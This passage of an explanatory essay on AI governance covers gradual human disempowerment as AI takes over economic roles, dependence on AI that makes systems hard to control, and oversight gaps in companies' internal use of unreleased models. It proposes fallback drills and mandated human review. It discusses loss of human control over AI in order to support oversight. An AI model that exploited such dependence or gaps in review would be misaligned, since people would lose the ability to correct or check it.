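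Something similar could happen to whole societies. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, people would lose much of their influence, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Governments that live on oil money are a partial comparison, since they depend less on taxpayers and many give their citizens little say.

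Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems less capable than a superintelligence can also be hard to control if people use them on a large enough scale or connect them to important decisions. A hospital could come to depend on a scheduling program that no doctor considers intelligent just because nobody remembers how to schedule operations without it.

The best answer is to make sure people can still take the work back. Airlines make pilots practice flying by hand, and a hospital or a power company could run without AI for a day now and then. If it couldn't manage, it would learn this while there was still time to retrain staff. Laws could also reserve some decisions for people and require people to check a minimum share of AI work.

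Competition makes it difficult for a company to check its AI's work carefully. A company that does so will be slower than one that doesn't, so it may need rules that bind its rivals too. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would come too late, because developers use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and never release some of them. Amodei supports placing outside evaluators within the companies, which could help oversee this internal use, but the evaluators would need enough time and staff to read more than one record in 2,000.
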